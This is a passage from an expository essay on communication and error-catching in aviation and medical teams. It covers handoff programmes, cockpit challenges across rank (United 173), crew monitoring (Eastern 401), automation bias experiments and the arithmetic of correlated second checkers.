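*Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014) describes the best-known test. Amy Starmer and colleagues introduced I-PASS on children's wards at nine teaching hospitals in the United States and Canada. At each hospital they counted errors for six months, spent six months introducing the programme, and then counted errors again in the same months of the following year. The hospitals started in three waves, which makes it less likely that an outside event explains the results. Besides getting a list of headings, the residents (doctors in training) attended a two-hour workshop and an hour of role-play, and senior doctors watched their handovers and gave them feedback.

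Research nurses searched the records for possible errors five days a week. Two doctors, who did not know whether an incident came from before or after the change, then classified each one. The study covered 10,740 admissions.

| Per 100 admissions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Preventable harm from care | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Non-preventable harm from care | 3.0 | 2.8 |

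Errors fell by 23 percent and preventable harm by 30 percent. Unpreventable harm changed only slightly, and the change was not statistically significant. This is a partial check on the results, because better handovers should not affect unpreventable harm. Handovers took 2.5 minutes per patient, compared with 2.4 before.

The effect may well be smaller elsewhere. The study had no control hospitals, and the nurses who collected the incidents knew whether they came from before or after the change. Error rates fell significantly at only six of the nine hospitals, although handovers improved at all of them. At one hospital the rate dropped from 54.0 to 29.8 per 100 admissions, and without that hospital the overall fall shrinks from 23 to about 17 percent. Medication errors, the most common kind, hardly changed. Because the hospitals introduced everything at once, nobody can tell how much of the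 benefit came from the format and how much from senior doctors starting to pay attention to handovers.

Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2023), in *Implementation of the I-PASS handoff program in diverse clinical environments*, extended the programme to 32 hospitals, including wards for adults. The share of spoken handovers that usually or always contained all five parts rose from 20 to 66 percent, and reports of harm from bad handovers fell by 47 percent. The fall in reported harm is weaker evidence than anything in the earlier study, because it comes from surveys of residents who knew the programme was under way, and only 58.6 percent of the surveys came back. Six of the researchers also hold equity in a company that sells I-PASS training, though they designed the study before the company existed and a separate team analysed the data.

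The most rigorous replication found no benefit to patients. *Implementing a program to improve handoffs and reduce adverse events* (Jorro-Barón, Suarez-Anzorena and colleagues, 2020) reports a randomised trial in six children's intensive care units in Argentina. All the units eventually adopted I-PASS, but at different times, so the researchers could compare units that had switched with units that had not. Staff followed the format much more closely afterwards, but preventable harm stayed at 60.4 events per 1,000 days in hospital. The trial was small, and its margin of error ran from a 26 percent fall to a 34 percent rise. A modest benefit is therefore still possible, but a 30 percent fall like the one in the North American study lies just outside that range. The effect may also differ on ordinary wards, because intensive care staff watch patients constantly and may catch an omission sooner.

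*Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* (Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues, 2022) similarly found that written handovers were still much better 18 months after the intervention, but readmissions and complications did not change significantly.

Reviewers cautiously favour structured handovers. McCarthy, Motala and colleagues (2025), in *Use of structured handoff protocols for within-hospital unit transitions*, rated the certainty of the evidence as moderate for I-PASS and low for SBAR, a simpler format (situation, background, assessment, recommendation). Another review, *Physician inpatient handoffs*, found 42 studies of handovers between hospital doctors, only six of which were randomised. It seems safe to say that a structured format with training and feedback changes what people tell each other. It probably prevents some harm on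 ordinary wards, but how much is uncertain.

### When good crews speak less

The I-PASS handovers took almost no extra time, but a doctor at a handover has nothing else to do. In a cockpit, a pilot who is repeating a message may also be flying the aircraft, and each readback occupies a frequency that other crews are waiting to use. If a crew confirms everything aloud, the important messages are harder to notice among the trivial ones.

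Readbacks also become less reliable with repetition, because a pilot who has read back thousands of clearances can repeat a string of numbers without thinking about them. The KLM first officer read back the route accurately while the aircraft was already rolling without permission. Repeating the exact words is a good way to check a number, but asking listeners to restate a plan in their own words, or asking them a question such as "what will you do if she needs more oxygen?", shows more about whether they understood it.

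Crews that talked more generally performed better in Ruffell Smith's simulator study. Foushee and a colleague later analysed the cockpit recordings and found that crews that shared more information about the flight, and acknowledged each other more, tended to make fewer errors. Later research on anticipatory communication (giving colleagues information before they ask for it) shows why the total amount of talk can be misleading. Researchers often measure anticipatory communication with an anticipation ratio, which is the number of times members pass on information divided by the number of times they request it. A crew that passes on 30 items and makes 10 requests has a ratio of 3. If it made 30 requests for the same 30 items, its ratio would be 1, and it would have talked more without sharing any more information.

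In *Adaptive Team Coordination* (1999), Elliot Entin and Daniel Serfaty trained naval teams to notice rising stress and to rely more on anticipating each other's needs. The trained teams performed better than a comparison group, and their communication changed as the theory predicts. In another 1999 experiment, Renée Stout and colleagues found that pairs who planned well beforehand had more similar mental models and communicated more efficiently when the workload was high. Both experiments used simulations, so the size of the effect in real operations is unknown.

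Good crews can speak less at the busiest moments because they spoke more earlier, and they mainly cut back on requests for information. This works only while everyone still understands the situation in the same way. After a surprise, members will be anticipating what was needed before the situation changed, so they have to go back to explicit messages and readbacks. It also makes sense to keep confirming anything that is dangerous to get wrong and hard to see, such as the altitude the aircraft is cleared to or who has control. A crew that has gone quiet because it is overloaded can sound much like one that is working smoothly. One way for a captain to tell the difference is to notice whether members still offer information without being asked.

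## Challenging a decision across a difference in rank

The KLM flight engineer at Tenerife needed a way to dispute a superior's wrong answer within seconds. In an accident at Portland, Oregon, the following year, the junior crew members had more than half an hour.

### United Airlines Flight 173

On the evening of 28 December 1978, a United DC-8 with 189 people aboard was approaching Portland with the first officer flying. When the captain lowered the landing gear, the crew heard a thump, the aircraft swung to the right, and only the nose wheel's green light came on. Investigators later found that the wheels were down, but a corroded joint had pulled apart, so the right-hand gear had fallen into place too fast and broken the switch that reports its position (NTSB, *United Airlines, Inc., McDonnell-Douglas, DC-8-61, Portland, Oregon*, 1979).

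The crew told air traffic control about the problem at 17:12 and began circling at 5,000 feet. They had about 13,300 pounds of fuel, enough for about an hour at roughly 220 pounds a minute. The flight engineer checked the mechanical indicators on top of the wings, which showed that the main gear was down and locked. United's manual allowed the captain to land on that evidence. At 17:40 the captain described the fault to the company's maintenance staff, who agreed that the crew had done everything possible. He planned to hold for another 15 or 20 minutes while the flight attendants prepared the passengers for an evacuation. He accepted 18:05 as an approximate landing time, but added "I'm not gonna hurry the girls" and gave the lead flight attendant no deadline.

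AVweb's *Close-Up*, a reprint of the accident report, gives the time of each remark about fuel. The last column below shows the fuel divided by 220 pounds a minute.

| Time | What the crew said | Fuel (pounds) | Minutes left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17:46 | The first officer asks the engineer how much fuel they have. | 5,000 | 23 |
| 17:48 | The first officer asks the captain what the fuel shows. | 5,000 | 23 |
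| 17:50 | The captain plans on another 15 minutes. The engineer says this will "really run us low on fuel here". | not stated | |
| 17:56 | The first officer asks the engineer again. | 4,000 | 18 |
| 18:02 | The engineer says, "We got about three on the fuel and that's it." | 3,000 | 14 |
| 18:06 | The first officer says they are losing an engine. The captain asks why, twice. "Fuel." | | |

Nobody in the cockpit calculated the figures in the last column aloud. Just after the 17:56 exchange, the captain sent the engineer to check on the cabin, then talked with the first officer for three minutes about the brakes and the evacuation. At 18:01, when they were about five miles from the airport, a controller told them to turn away from it. The first officer accepted the turn and the captain did not object. The captain answered the engineer's 18:02 warning with "Okay" and an instruction about what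 to do with the fuel pumps after touchdown.

When the first engine failed, the aircraft was more than 17 miles from the runway. It crashed in a wooded suburb at about 18:15, about six miles short of the airport. Eight passengers, a flight attendant and the flight engineer died.

The NTSB judged that the crew could have landed safely within 30 to 40 minutes of the original fault. It concluded that the accident probably happened because the captain failed to monitor the fuel and to respond to what his crew told him about it. It found that the other two crew members contributed by failing either to grasp how critical the fuel was or to get their concern across to him. United's operations manual already required every crew member to advise the captain immediately of any departure from safe practice. The board recommended that airlines teach "participative management" to captains and assertiveness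 to everyone else in the cockpit.

The investigators were not sure that the first officer realised how soon the fuel would run out. They reasoned that a crew who understood the situation would have talked about the time remaining, and nobody did so until it was too late. People usually tell this as the story of a junior who knew and would not say so, and a summary that AVweb prints alongside the report states that he knew the fuel was low but failed to express his concern convincingly. If the investigators were right, training in assertiveness would not have been enough, because the first officer knew how many pounds of fuel remained but had not concluded that the situation was alarming. The captain was not overbearing either. He was considerate towards the cabin crew and in no hurry, and the board criticised him in one of its findings for failing to make timely decisions.

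### Why juniors hint

A first officer who asks about fuel three times in ten minutes is probably worried. There are several reasons he might ask a question instead of saying "we have to land".

A copilot may fear what will happen if he is blunt, because the captain can complain to the chief pilot or make the next three days unpleasant. The copilot Foushee describes, by contrast, had an approachable captain and hesitated out of habit.

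A first officer may assume that the captain knows better, which is usually a sound assumption because captains tend to have more experience. *Status and Cockpit Dynamics* (Milanovich, Driskell and colleagues, 1998) attributes this deference to status generalisation, in which people treat someone's standing as a guide to their competence at the group's task, rather than to a personality flaw or a missing skill. The same process affects influence between officers and enlisted personnel, and between men and women. On this account, replacing a domineering captain with a pleasant one would reduce the deference but not remove it.

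A first officer who is uncertain also has reason to ask a question. The captain may have a good reason for waiting that the first officer has missed, and asking is a way to find out without an argument. Politeness is another reason to be indirect, because correcting a captain implies that the captain has overlooked something, while a hint lets the captain fix the mistake as if nobody had noticed it. Linguists call this softening mitigated speech.

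People presumably keep hinting because hints normally work. An attentive captain who hears "fifteen minutes?" will glance at the fuel gauge. But the listener has to work out what the speaker wants, and a captain absorbed in a landing-gear fault has little attention to spare for that.

### How captains and first officers word a request

Fischer and Orasanu (1999), in *Cultural Diversity and Crew Communication*, measured how rank affects wording. They gave 157 male pilots from three US airlines eight short descriptions of incidents where the other pilot, who was flying, had made an error. In one, the aircraft was heading for a thunderstorm 25 miles away. The 69 captains read about errors by a first officer, and the 88 first officers read about the same errors by a captain. Each pilot wrote the exact words they would use. The researchers sorted the requests into six types, listed here roughly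 from most to least direct.

| Type of request | Example |
|---|---|
| Command | "Turn 30° right." |
| Crew obligation statement | "I think we need to deviate right about now." |
| Crew suggestion | "Let's go around the weather." |
| Query | "Which direction would you like to deviate?" |
| Preference | "I think it would be wise to turn left or right." |
| Hint | "That return at 25 miles looks mean." |

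Captains mostly gave commands, while first officers mostly hinted. Fischer's *Cultural Variability in Crew Discourse*, a fuller account of the same project, reports that captains used commands three times as often as first officers did, and hints a third as often.

Captains and first officers both became more direct as the danger rose. Commands rose from 47 to 63 percent of captains' requests. Commands, obligation statements and suggestions, the more direct forms, rose from 24 to 47 percent of first officers' requests, but hints were still their most common choice. First officers hinted more when a dangerous error would also embarrass the captain, which is worrying because serious mistakes are often embarrassing. The researchers repeated the exercise with 376 pilots from three European countries and about 30 American women pilots. The gap between the ranks was smaller among the European pilots,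 and the women's wording also depended much more on rank than on gender.

In a final study, 63 pilots from one US airline rated how well each type of request would work on them. Captains and first officers both preferred obligation statements to commands, even when the risk was high. They also gave higher ratings to requests that came with a reason, and did not think the reason made the request less direct. Captains rated hints from first officers above commands, so a first officer who hints may be right about what the captain prefers.

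Fischer and Orasanu defined an effective request as one that suits the problem "while maintaining a positive crew climate", which counts against bluntness in these ratings. The captains had also just read a description that spelled out the problem, so they could not miss the point of a hint as a busy captain can. All the pilots wrote their answers at leisure, so nobody knows how closely those answers match what they would say in flight. The studies establish fairly well that first officers start with a hint, but they do not show what first officers do when the hint fails, because each pilot wrote only an opening attempt. Fischer suggested that training should teach the follow-up.

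### Graded assertion

Graded assertion is one such follow-up, a fixed sequence of increasingly direct challenges to a decision that seems unsafe. A typical version has five steps. The invented lines below show how the first officer of Flight 173 might have used it at 17:56, when the engineer had just told him that 4,000 pounds of fuel remained.

1. Get the captain's attention: "Captain, I need you to stop and listen to this."
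2. State the concern: "I'm worried about our fuel."
3. State the problem, in facts that the captain can check: "We have 4,000 pounds and we're burning 220 a minute. The engines will stop at about quarter past six."
4. Propose an action and ask for an answer: "We need to land now, and the cabin can finish getting ready on the way in. Do you agree?"
5. Take over, if the captain still does not respond and the danger is growing: "I'm turning for the airport and declaring an emergency."

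This first officer was already flying, so did not need to take control from the captain. Otherwise, the first officer would have started the last step by saying "I have control". The captain can end the sequence at any point by acting on the problem or pointing out something that resolves it, such as a fuel tank that the first officer forgot to count.

The third step would have required someone to do the division that nobody on Flight 173 did. The procedure can therefore help a junior who is uneasy but has not yet worked out why. A captain who has learned the same sequence can also tell how worried the junior is from the step they have reached. "I'm worried about our fuel" might otherwise sound like a passing remark, but a captain who recognises it as the second step will expect the third to follow.

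The first four steps take perhaps twenty seconds. A pilot who sees the aircraft sinking too fast at 300 feet doesn't have that long and should start with the action ("Go around!") and explain afterwards.

Taking over is the hardest step, and not every first officer in Harper and colleagues' simulator experiment managed it. Some organisations, including hospitals, use a two-challenge rule, under which a person who has challenged twice without an adequate reply must act. The rule makes this step easier because the junior is following a procedure rather than personally judging the captain unfit. The NeuroLeadership Institute's *What Pilots and Nurses Can Teach Organizations About Decision-Making* says the rule radically improves team performance, but this is a consultancy's blog post and weak evidence for such a large effect.

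The evidence for graded assertion is indirect. Fischer and Orasanu did not test the sequence of steps, but their ratings favour the wording of the middle ones, which give a reason and say what "we" need to do. The advice has also been hard to put into practice. After a 2009 crash in which a first officer did not press the captain to abandon an approach with faulty flaps, the NTSB again asked for assertiveness training, thirty years after Portland. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the board this time wanted role-play or simulator exercises, which would also teach captains to support an assertive first officer.

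### What the captain has to do

If a captain makes a mistake and nobody objects, the captain may take the silence as agreement and become more confident of being right. The NTSB made this point about Flight 173, and the risk gives captains a selfish reason to encourage dissent.

A captain can make it easier for junior crew to challenge a decision by inviting them at the briefing to speak up, before there is anything to object to. A captain who says "I haven't flown into Portland since the spring, so tell me if I miss something" admits to being fallible and makes correcting mistakes part of the first officer's job. The captain should repeat the invitation in an emergency, when a first officer may reasonably wonder whether it still applies.

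A captain can also speak last. If the captain of Flight 173 had opened a discussion at 17:50 by asking, "How long do you two think we can hold?", the engineer could have raised his worry by answering. But the captain had already said that he was planning on another fifteen minutes, so raising it meant disagreeing with him. Speaking last takes time, so it suits decisions that can wait a minute or two. If an engine fails during take-off, whoever the procedures designate must decide immediately.

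The captain then has to acknowledge the challenge in a way that shows he or she has understood it. "Three thousand, so how many minutes is that?" would have done this better than "Okay", because it uses the important part of the message. If the captain decides against the challenge, giving the reason lets the first officer check it, and thanking the first officer makes the next challenge more likely.

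Pandolfo, Reader and Gillespie (2025), in *Safety listening in high-risk situations*, found that crews who engaged with a concern developed shared and accurate situation awareness of the risk. Pandolfo (2025), in the doctoral thesis *Safety listening*, reports an analysis of 412 incidents in which good listening restored the team's situation awareness after it had broken down, and made the incidents less severe. It is hard to be sure that listening reduced the severity, because a crew with a mild problem has more time to listen.

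### What recordings from accidents show

The recommendations after Portland assume that accidents happen partly because juniors keep quiet. Noort, Reader and Gillespie (2021), in *Safety voice and safety listening during aviation accidents*, checked this against transcripts of cockpit recordings from 172 accidents between 1962 and 2018. They and their assistants read 14,128 turns of conversation by captains, first officers and flight engineers, and marked each turn in which someone raised a hazard, which they call safety voice. They then recorded whether the crew acted on the concern, agreed with it, rejected it or ignored it in the next three turns, which they call safety listening.

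Someone raised a hazard in all but two of the accidents, and one of those two was an Air India flight destroyed by a bomb. On average, speakers raised a hazard in about 14 percent of the turns in a transcript. Every recorded response was favourable in 82 accidents, but crews repeatedly ignored or rejected concerns in 33. Crews responded less favourably to juniors than to captains. On Kalitta 808, a cargo flight, the engineer warned twice about low airspeed while the others were searching for a light on the ground, and the aircraft stalled. Crews that listened poorly also raised fewer hazards, although listening explained only about 4 percent of the difference between accidents.

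Noort and colleagues conclude that speaking up is not sufficient to prevent harm, and this seems right. But it does not follow that juniors in accidents nearly always challenge their captains, because their count of speaking up includes hazards that captains raised themselves and remarks made at any time. One of the paper's examples of a concern that led to immediate action is the first officer of Flight 173 saying "We can't make anything" less than two minutes before the crash.

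The sample also consists entirely of accidents. If a first officer says "go around" and the captain does, nobody publishes the transcript. The recordings therefore cannot show how often a challenge works, only that these accidents rarely involved total silence. The coding is also somewhat uncertain, because the researchers checked agreement between coders on only two transcripts.

Surprisingly, crews in accidents after about 1981, when CRM training began, raised fewer hazards than earlier crews, though they listened better. The researchers suggest that captains who listen need fewer repeated warnings, or that successful challenges prevented some accidents and so kept those flights out of the sample. Both explanations are plausible, but aircraft, procedures and crew sizes changed over the same decades, and the study cannot separate their effects from those of the training.

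### First officers who hesitate, and psychological safety

A recording cannot capture a concern that nobody voiced, so researchers have to ask pilots about it. For *The Persistence of Safety Silence*, Perkins, Ghosh and colleagues (2022) surveyed 822 pilots about their time as first officers. Two-thirds said they had hesitated to speak up about a safety concern between one and ten times a year. Some described captains who micromanaged or belittled them. Captains who invited feedback, used inclusive language and admitted they could be wrong made it easier to speak up.

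AIN's *ACSF Forum Highlights Good Work Culture* (2022) reports further figures from a talk by Perkins. Seventy-five percent of those surveyed had hesitated to share a safety concern because of cockpit culture, and 57 percent had felt silenced after raising one. Ninety-three percent of first officers said they sometimes or always felt they had to adapt to the captain's style.

These answers rely on memory, and pilots with a bad captain to complain about may have been more likely to respond. A pilot who hesitates may also still speak up, and a few hesitations a year is a small number for someone who may make hundreds of flights. In another survey, by the research programme Future Sky Safety, 80 percent of pilots responded favourably when asked whether captains encourage their crews to speak up about the captain's own decisions, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. The two results can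 both be true, because a first officer may hesitate even when the captain has asked to hear objections.

Perkins and colleagues find that many cockpits lack psychological safety, a term that the organisational psychologist Amy Edmondson made widely known. It means a team's shared belief that its members can ask a question, admit a mistake or disagree without being humiliated or punished. A psychologically safe team can still have discomfort and criticism, though people sometimes take the term to mean the absence of both. A captain can reject a first officer's suggestion and tell them that their last approach was sloppy, and the team can still be psychologically safe, as long as nobody is humiliated or punished for speaking up.

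Assertiveness training gives first officers words and practice that they take with them from one crew to the next. Psychological safety, however, belongs to a particular team and depends heavily on how its leader reacts, so the same first officer may speak freely under one captain and stay silent under another. Even someone who has learned all five steps of graded assertion may decide not to use them if they expect a sneer in response. Training only junior crew members therefore puts the whole burden on the people with the most to lose by speaking up.

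A crew can have psychological safety and still lack the words or the calculations it needs to challenge a decision. Nothing on the recording from Flight 173 suggests that the captain would have punished a plain statement about fuel. The crew needed someone to convert the remaining pounds of fuel into minutes of flight, and psychological safety could only have made it easier to report the result.

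Pollitt and colleagues list Edmondson's research among the advances that do not always reach CRM courses. In a later dissertation using data from 1,600 pilots at a large US airline, Perkins found that training in interpersonal skills, including psychological safety, reduced how often pilots silenced themselves. Trust is harder to build in airline crews because they change so often. Staff on a hospital ward or in an office can develop it over months, whereas a captain may have only the briefing and the first few exchanges of the day.

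### Whether a flatter hierarchy is safer

There is some evidence that cockpits would be safer with less hierarchy, but it is weaker than it first appears. The NTSB (1994) reviewed crew errors in accident flights and found that first officers were responsible for 54 of the 70 failures to monitor or challenge the other pilot. In more than 80 percent of the cases, however, the first officer was the pilot who was not flying, and so had the job of monitoring. The first officers' large share of these failures may therefore reflect their task rather than their rank.

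Captains and first officers usually take turns flying, so if rank made no difference, one might expect the captain to be flying in about half of the accidents. The second figure may be higher because first officers are slower to correct captains than captains are to correct first officers. But captains may also keep the most difficult landings for themselves, which would produce the same figure even if first officers always spoke up.

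Noort and colleagues found that, across airlines, juniors raised fewer hazards and captains raised more where the national culture was more accepting of differences in power. They also cite experimental work in which a shallower hierarchy encouraged people to speak up. All this evidence suggests that a steep authority gradient suppresses information. None of it compares the safety of crews with steep and flat hierarchies on ordinary flights, so the size of the safety benefit from a flatter hierarchy is unknown.

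A crew also needs someone to make final decisions. Too little command was as much a problem on Flight 173 as too much. The captain was responsible for assigning someone to watch the fuel and setting a deadline for preparing the cabin, but he did neither. Three crew members of equal rank might have discussed the landing gear for just as long.

Separating the authority to decide from the right to be heard therefore helps, since rank usually combines them. A captain can keep all of the authority and still want to hear every doubt. The surveys and experiments described here mostly support making it easier to be heard. They give little reason to divide the authority, except in the last step of graded assertion, when a captain has stopped responding.

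If junior crew members voice every doubt, captains will hear many false alarms, because most doubts turn out to be unfounded. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a first officer feels uneasy on 1,000 approaches, ten of which are dangerous. If the first officer speaks only when nearly certain, they might catch four of the ten and raise six false alarms. If they speak whenever they have a real doubt, they might catch nine and raise 90 false alarms. Speaking up more often catches five more dangerous approaches, but ten out of every eleven challenges are now mistaken, and the captain might understandably stop paying attention.

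The harm done by false alarms depends on how much each challenge disrupts the flight. If each one made the crew abandon the landing, the 84 extra false alarms would cause 84 needless go-arounds, each of which burns fuel and adds work near the ground. If each is a ten-second question, they take up 14 minutes in total over a thousand approaches. Graded assertion limits the disruption because the first officer starts with words and takes the controls only in the rare case that words have failed. A first officer can therefore speak up on a slight doubt, but should need much stronger grounds to take over. The captain has to accept about ten needless interruptions for every warning that matters, and to answer all of them civilly.

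## Monitoring one another and catching errors, including those of automation

A first officer can't challenge an error that nobody has noticed. Since the late 1990s, many CRM courses have taught crews to notice errors as part of error management, which is based on the idea that even the best-trained people make mistakes, so crews need ways to catch mistakes as well as prevent them.

Helmreich and colleagues argued that the main purpose of CRM should be to manage errors, and described three lines of defence. A crew can avoid an error, trap it before it takes effect, or mitigate its consequences. In their example, a crew enters the wrong waypoint (a named position on the route) in the flight computer of a highly automated aircraft. If nobody catches the mistake, the autopilot may fly a working aircraft into a mountain.

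- Avoid: the pilots brief the approach and its pitfalls, such as two waypoints with similar names, and tell each other what they are entering.
- Trap: before the new route takes effect, the other pilot compares the entry with the chart and spots the wrong name.
- Mitigate: the aircraft has already turned the wrong way, but a pilot who is watching its position asks why it is heading east, and the crew turns back before it reaches high ground.

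The skills are much the same at each stage, but the later a crew catches an error, the harder it is to correct. Trapping a wrong flight computer entry takes a few seconds of retyping, while mitigating it can mean manoeuvring near a mountain. Helmreich and colleagues also wanted airlines to stop punishing honest errors, because an airline that hears about errors can look for their causes. They had no data yet on whether the new approach reduced accidents. Several airlines had taught crews one of its main techniques, verifying each other's changes to the flight computer, but observers on ordinary flights found that a significant percentage of pilots did not do it.

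### Threats, errors and how many go unnoticed

Threat and error management extends the idea to problems the crew did not cause. *Defensive Flying for Pilots* (Merritt and Klinect, 2006) compares it to defensive driving. A threat comes from outside the crew and complicates the flight, such as a storm or a wrong fuel figure from a dispatcher. An error is something the crew does or fails to do. A badly handled error can lead to another error or to an "undesired aircraft state", such as flying at the wrong altitude. For example, a controller might change the runway late (a threat), the pilots might rush and skip a checklist item (an error), and the aircraft might then approach with its flaps in the wrong position (an undesired state).

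The model grew out of line observation, in which trained observers ride in the cockpit on ordinary flights and the airline promises not to use anything they record against the crew. Researchers at the University of Texas and Delta Air Lines developed the method in 1994 to see whether pilots used their CRM training at work. Klinect, Murray and colleagues (2003) report that the researchers later began recording threats and errors too. They assumed that crews meet both every day and that what matters is how crews manage them. Merritt and Klinect report results from more than 4,500 flights at 25 airlines.

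| What observers recorded | Result |
|---|---|
| Threats per flight | 4.2 |
| Threats that led to a crew error | about 10% |
| Flights with at least one crew error | about 80% |
| Errors per flight | about 3 |
| Errors that the crew did not detect or did not respond to | about 45% |
| Errors that led to another error or an undesired state | about 25% |

On an average flight, then, one or two errors got no response. Since 45 percent of errors got no response and only 25 percent had a bad result, at least 20 percent got no response and did no harm. This is bad for vigilance, because pilots who stop checking will usually see no harm come of it. The 45 percent includes errors that a pilot noticed but thought too small to mention, so the share that nobody noticed must be lower. But the observers can't have counted errors that they missed themselves.

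*Intentionally Noncompliant* (Werfelman, 2013) reports that in a larger set of more than 20,000 flights, crews rated poor or marginal for monitoring and cross-checking were twice as likely to mismanage errors and end up in an undesired state. The same observers rated the crews and recorded their errors, so some may have marked a crew down for monitoring because they had just watched it mishandle an error. The figures come from a talk by James Klinect, who runs the organisation that collects the data.

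Klinect also reported that the monitoring pilot rarely spoke up when a colleague who was flying by hand let the speed drift. Monitoring pilots were more likely to mention an unstable approach if weather or air traffic control had contributed to it than if the cause was poor flying. Similarly, first officers in Fischer and Orasanu's study became less direct when an error would embarrass the captain. Pilots may therefore have noticed some of the errors in these records but been too polite to mention them.

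### Eastern Air Lines Flight 401

On the night of 29 December 1972, a Lockheed TriStar with 176 people aboard was approaching Miami when the green light for its nose wheel failed to come on. The captain broke off the landing, climbed to 2,000 feet over the Everglades and told the first officer to engage the autopilot. The first officer took out the light fitting, and it jammed when he tried to put it back. The captain sent the flight engineer into a bay below the cockpit to look at the wheel, and a company maintenance specialist riding in the cockpit went down to help.

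Meanwhile the autopilot had stopped holding the altitude, probably because one of the pilots had nudged the control column, and the aircraft began to descend gently. When it was 250 feet too low, a chime sounded for half a second, but nobody reacted. A controller saw an altitude of 900 feet on the radar and asked, "how are things comin' along out there?" The crew said they wanted to turn back towards the airport, and the controller, who knew that the radar sometimes briefly showed a wrong altitude, approved the turn. A few seconds before the crash, the first officer said, "We did something to the altitude." The captain answered, "What?" The crash killed 101 people. The nose wheel had been down all along, and its light had not come on because the bulbs had burnt out.

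The NTSB attributed the accident to the crew's failure to monitor the flight instruments during the last four minutes. Nobody in the cockpit was holding back a worry about the altitude, so rank had little to do with it. Each pilot could assume that the autopilot was holding the aircraft level, and that the other pilot would notice if it wasn't. The controller had the right information but asked an open question, which the crew took to be about the landing gear, when a statement such as "I show you at 900 feet" would have been just as short.

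### Dividing the work between the person acting and the person monitoring

Airlines now make monitoring a job that belongs to one named person. The pilot flying controls the aircraft's path, either by hand or through the autopilot. The pilot monitoring checks that path, and normally handles the radio and checklists too. A typical procedure has six steps:

1. The pilots agree who is flying. Somebody is always the pilot flying, even when the autopilot is on, and they swap roles aloud.
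2. They agree what the monitor will watch and how large a deviation has to be before the monitor calls it out, such as 10 knots of speed.
3. They verbalize, verify and monitor every new autopilot setting, and the monitor checks it against the chart or the controller's instruction before it takes effect.
4. If the monitor sees a deviation, they name it ("Speed"), and the pilot flying corrects it. If no correction follows, the monitor starts on the steps of graded assertion.
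5. A monitor who has to look away, for instance to reprogram the flight computer, says so first. The pilot flying then puts other tasks aside until the monitor is back.
6. When something breaks, the captain assigns one pilot to fly and do nothing else before anyone works on the fault.

On Flight 401, the sixth step would have left one pilot watching the altitude while the other dealt with the light. A fault attracts everyone's attention because it is new and looks solvable, while an altimeter that has read 2,000 feet for several minutes seems to need none.

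The division of work breaks down when one pilot starts doing the other's job. Merritt and Klinect list this as an error in its own right, such as when the pilot flying makes their own changes to the automation. The change may be correct, but if the monitoring pilot was talking to air traffic control at the time, they will be mistaken about what the autopilot is about to do.

### Automation bias

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on an automated system, even when other information contradicts it. This leads to two kinds of error. In an error of omission, people miss a problem because the automated system did not report it. In an error of commission, they follow an automated instruction without checking it, or despite other evidence that it is wrong. The crew of Flight 401 made something close to an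 error of omission, because no system clearly alerted them that they were descending. A pilot who shuts down a healthy engine because of a false fire warning, even though the engine's other instruments are normal, makes an error of commission.

*Automation*, a report to NASA by the psychologist Linda Skitka on research with Kathleen Mosier, describes an experiment with 80 students. They used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching gauges and a map, and had to press a button whenever certain events occurred. Half of them had an automated aid that announced the events and said what to do. The aid failed to announce six events out of 100 and gave six wrong instructions. The students who used it knew that it could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

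Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, although the correct information was on the same screen. Yet they gave more correct responses overall, about 89 out of 100 compared with 84. Because the aid prevented more errors than it caused, it makes sense to keep it and get people to check it.

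Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more omission errors (correlation 0.44) and more commission errors (correlation 0.66).

### Crews compared with people working alone

On an airliner, a second pilot could catch what the first one misses because of automation bias. Skitka tested this idea with 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. In each pair, the "pilot" steered and pressed the buttons, and both partners were responsible for watching the display. The "copilot" was also given multiplication problems to stand in for a real copilot's other work.

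The second person made no significant difference to either kind of error. Overall, participants made an average of 1.85 omissions and 3.25 commissions, out of a possible six of each. Skitka tested other remedies in the same experiment. Half the participants saw the word "Verify" on the screen with every automated instruction, which had no effect. Each participant also received one of three kinds of training, which affected only the errors of commission.

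| Training | Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| You can check the aid's instructions | 3.84 |
| You must check them | 3.31 |
| You must check them, with an explanation of automation bias and the errors it causes | 2.59 |

Only the group that learned about the bias did significantly better than the others, and its members still followed more than 40% of the wrong instructions. No form of training reduced omissions. This makes some sense, because people can check a wrong instruction, but nothing prompts them to look for an event that the aid misses.

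These were students with a few minutes of practice, and airline pilots might do better. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues published a parallel experiment with aircrews in 2001. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, count it as another study with no obvious benefit from teamwork. The aircrew study is weaker evidence on this point than the student experiment because, according to Skitka, it had no single pilots to compare the crews with.

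### The arithmetic of a second checker

A second person adds surprisingly little, since by simple arithmetic they should add a lot. Suppose two checkers each miss 20 percent of errors. If their misses are independent, meaning that one checker's miss doesn't make the other more or less likely to miss the same error, both will miss only 20 percent of 20 percent, or 4 percent. Out of 1,000 errors, one checker would miss 200 and two would miss 40.

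However, checkers often miss the same errors. If *p* is the share of errors that each one misses and *ρ* (rho) is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

The first term, *p*², is the result for independent checkers. The second is the covariance between the two checkers' scores when each miss counts as 1 and each catch as 0, and it is the amount by which the rate of shared misses exceeds *p*². It equals the correlation, *ρ*, times the variance of a single checker's scores, *p*(1 − *p*). With *p* at 0.2 and *ρ* at 0.5, the formula gives 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.12, or 12 percent.

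| Correlation between misses | Both miss | Errors that get through, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 40 |
| 0.25 | 8% | 80 |
| 0.5 | 12% | 120 |
| 1 | 20% | 200 |

If the two checkers' misses have a correlation of 0.5, the second checker catches only 80 of the 200 errors that the first one misses, instead of the 160 it would catch if their misses were independent. At a correlation of 1, it catches none of them.

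Anything two checkers have in common can make them miss the same errors. They may read the same faulty instrument, have learned the same wrong procedure from the same instructor, or both be tired at four in the morning. A briefing can also give two pilots the same mistaken picture of the approach, so that a wrong waypoint looks right to both.

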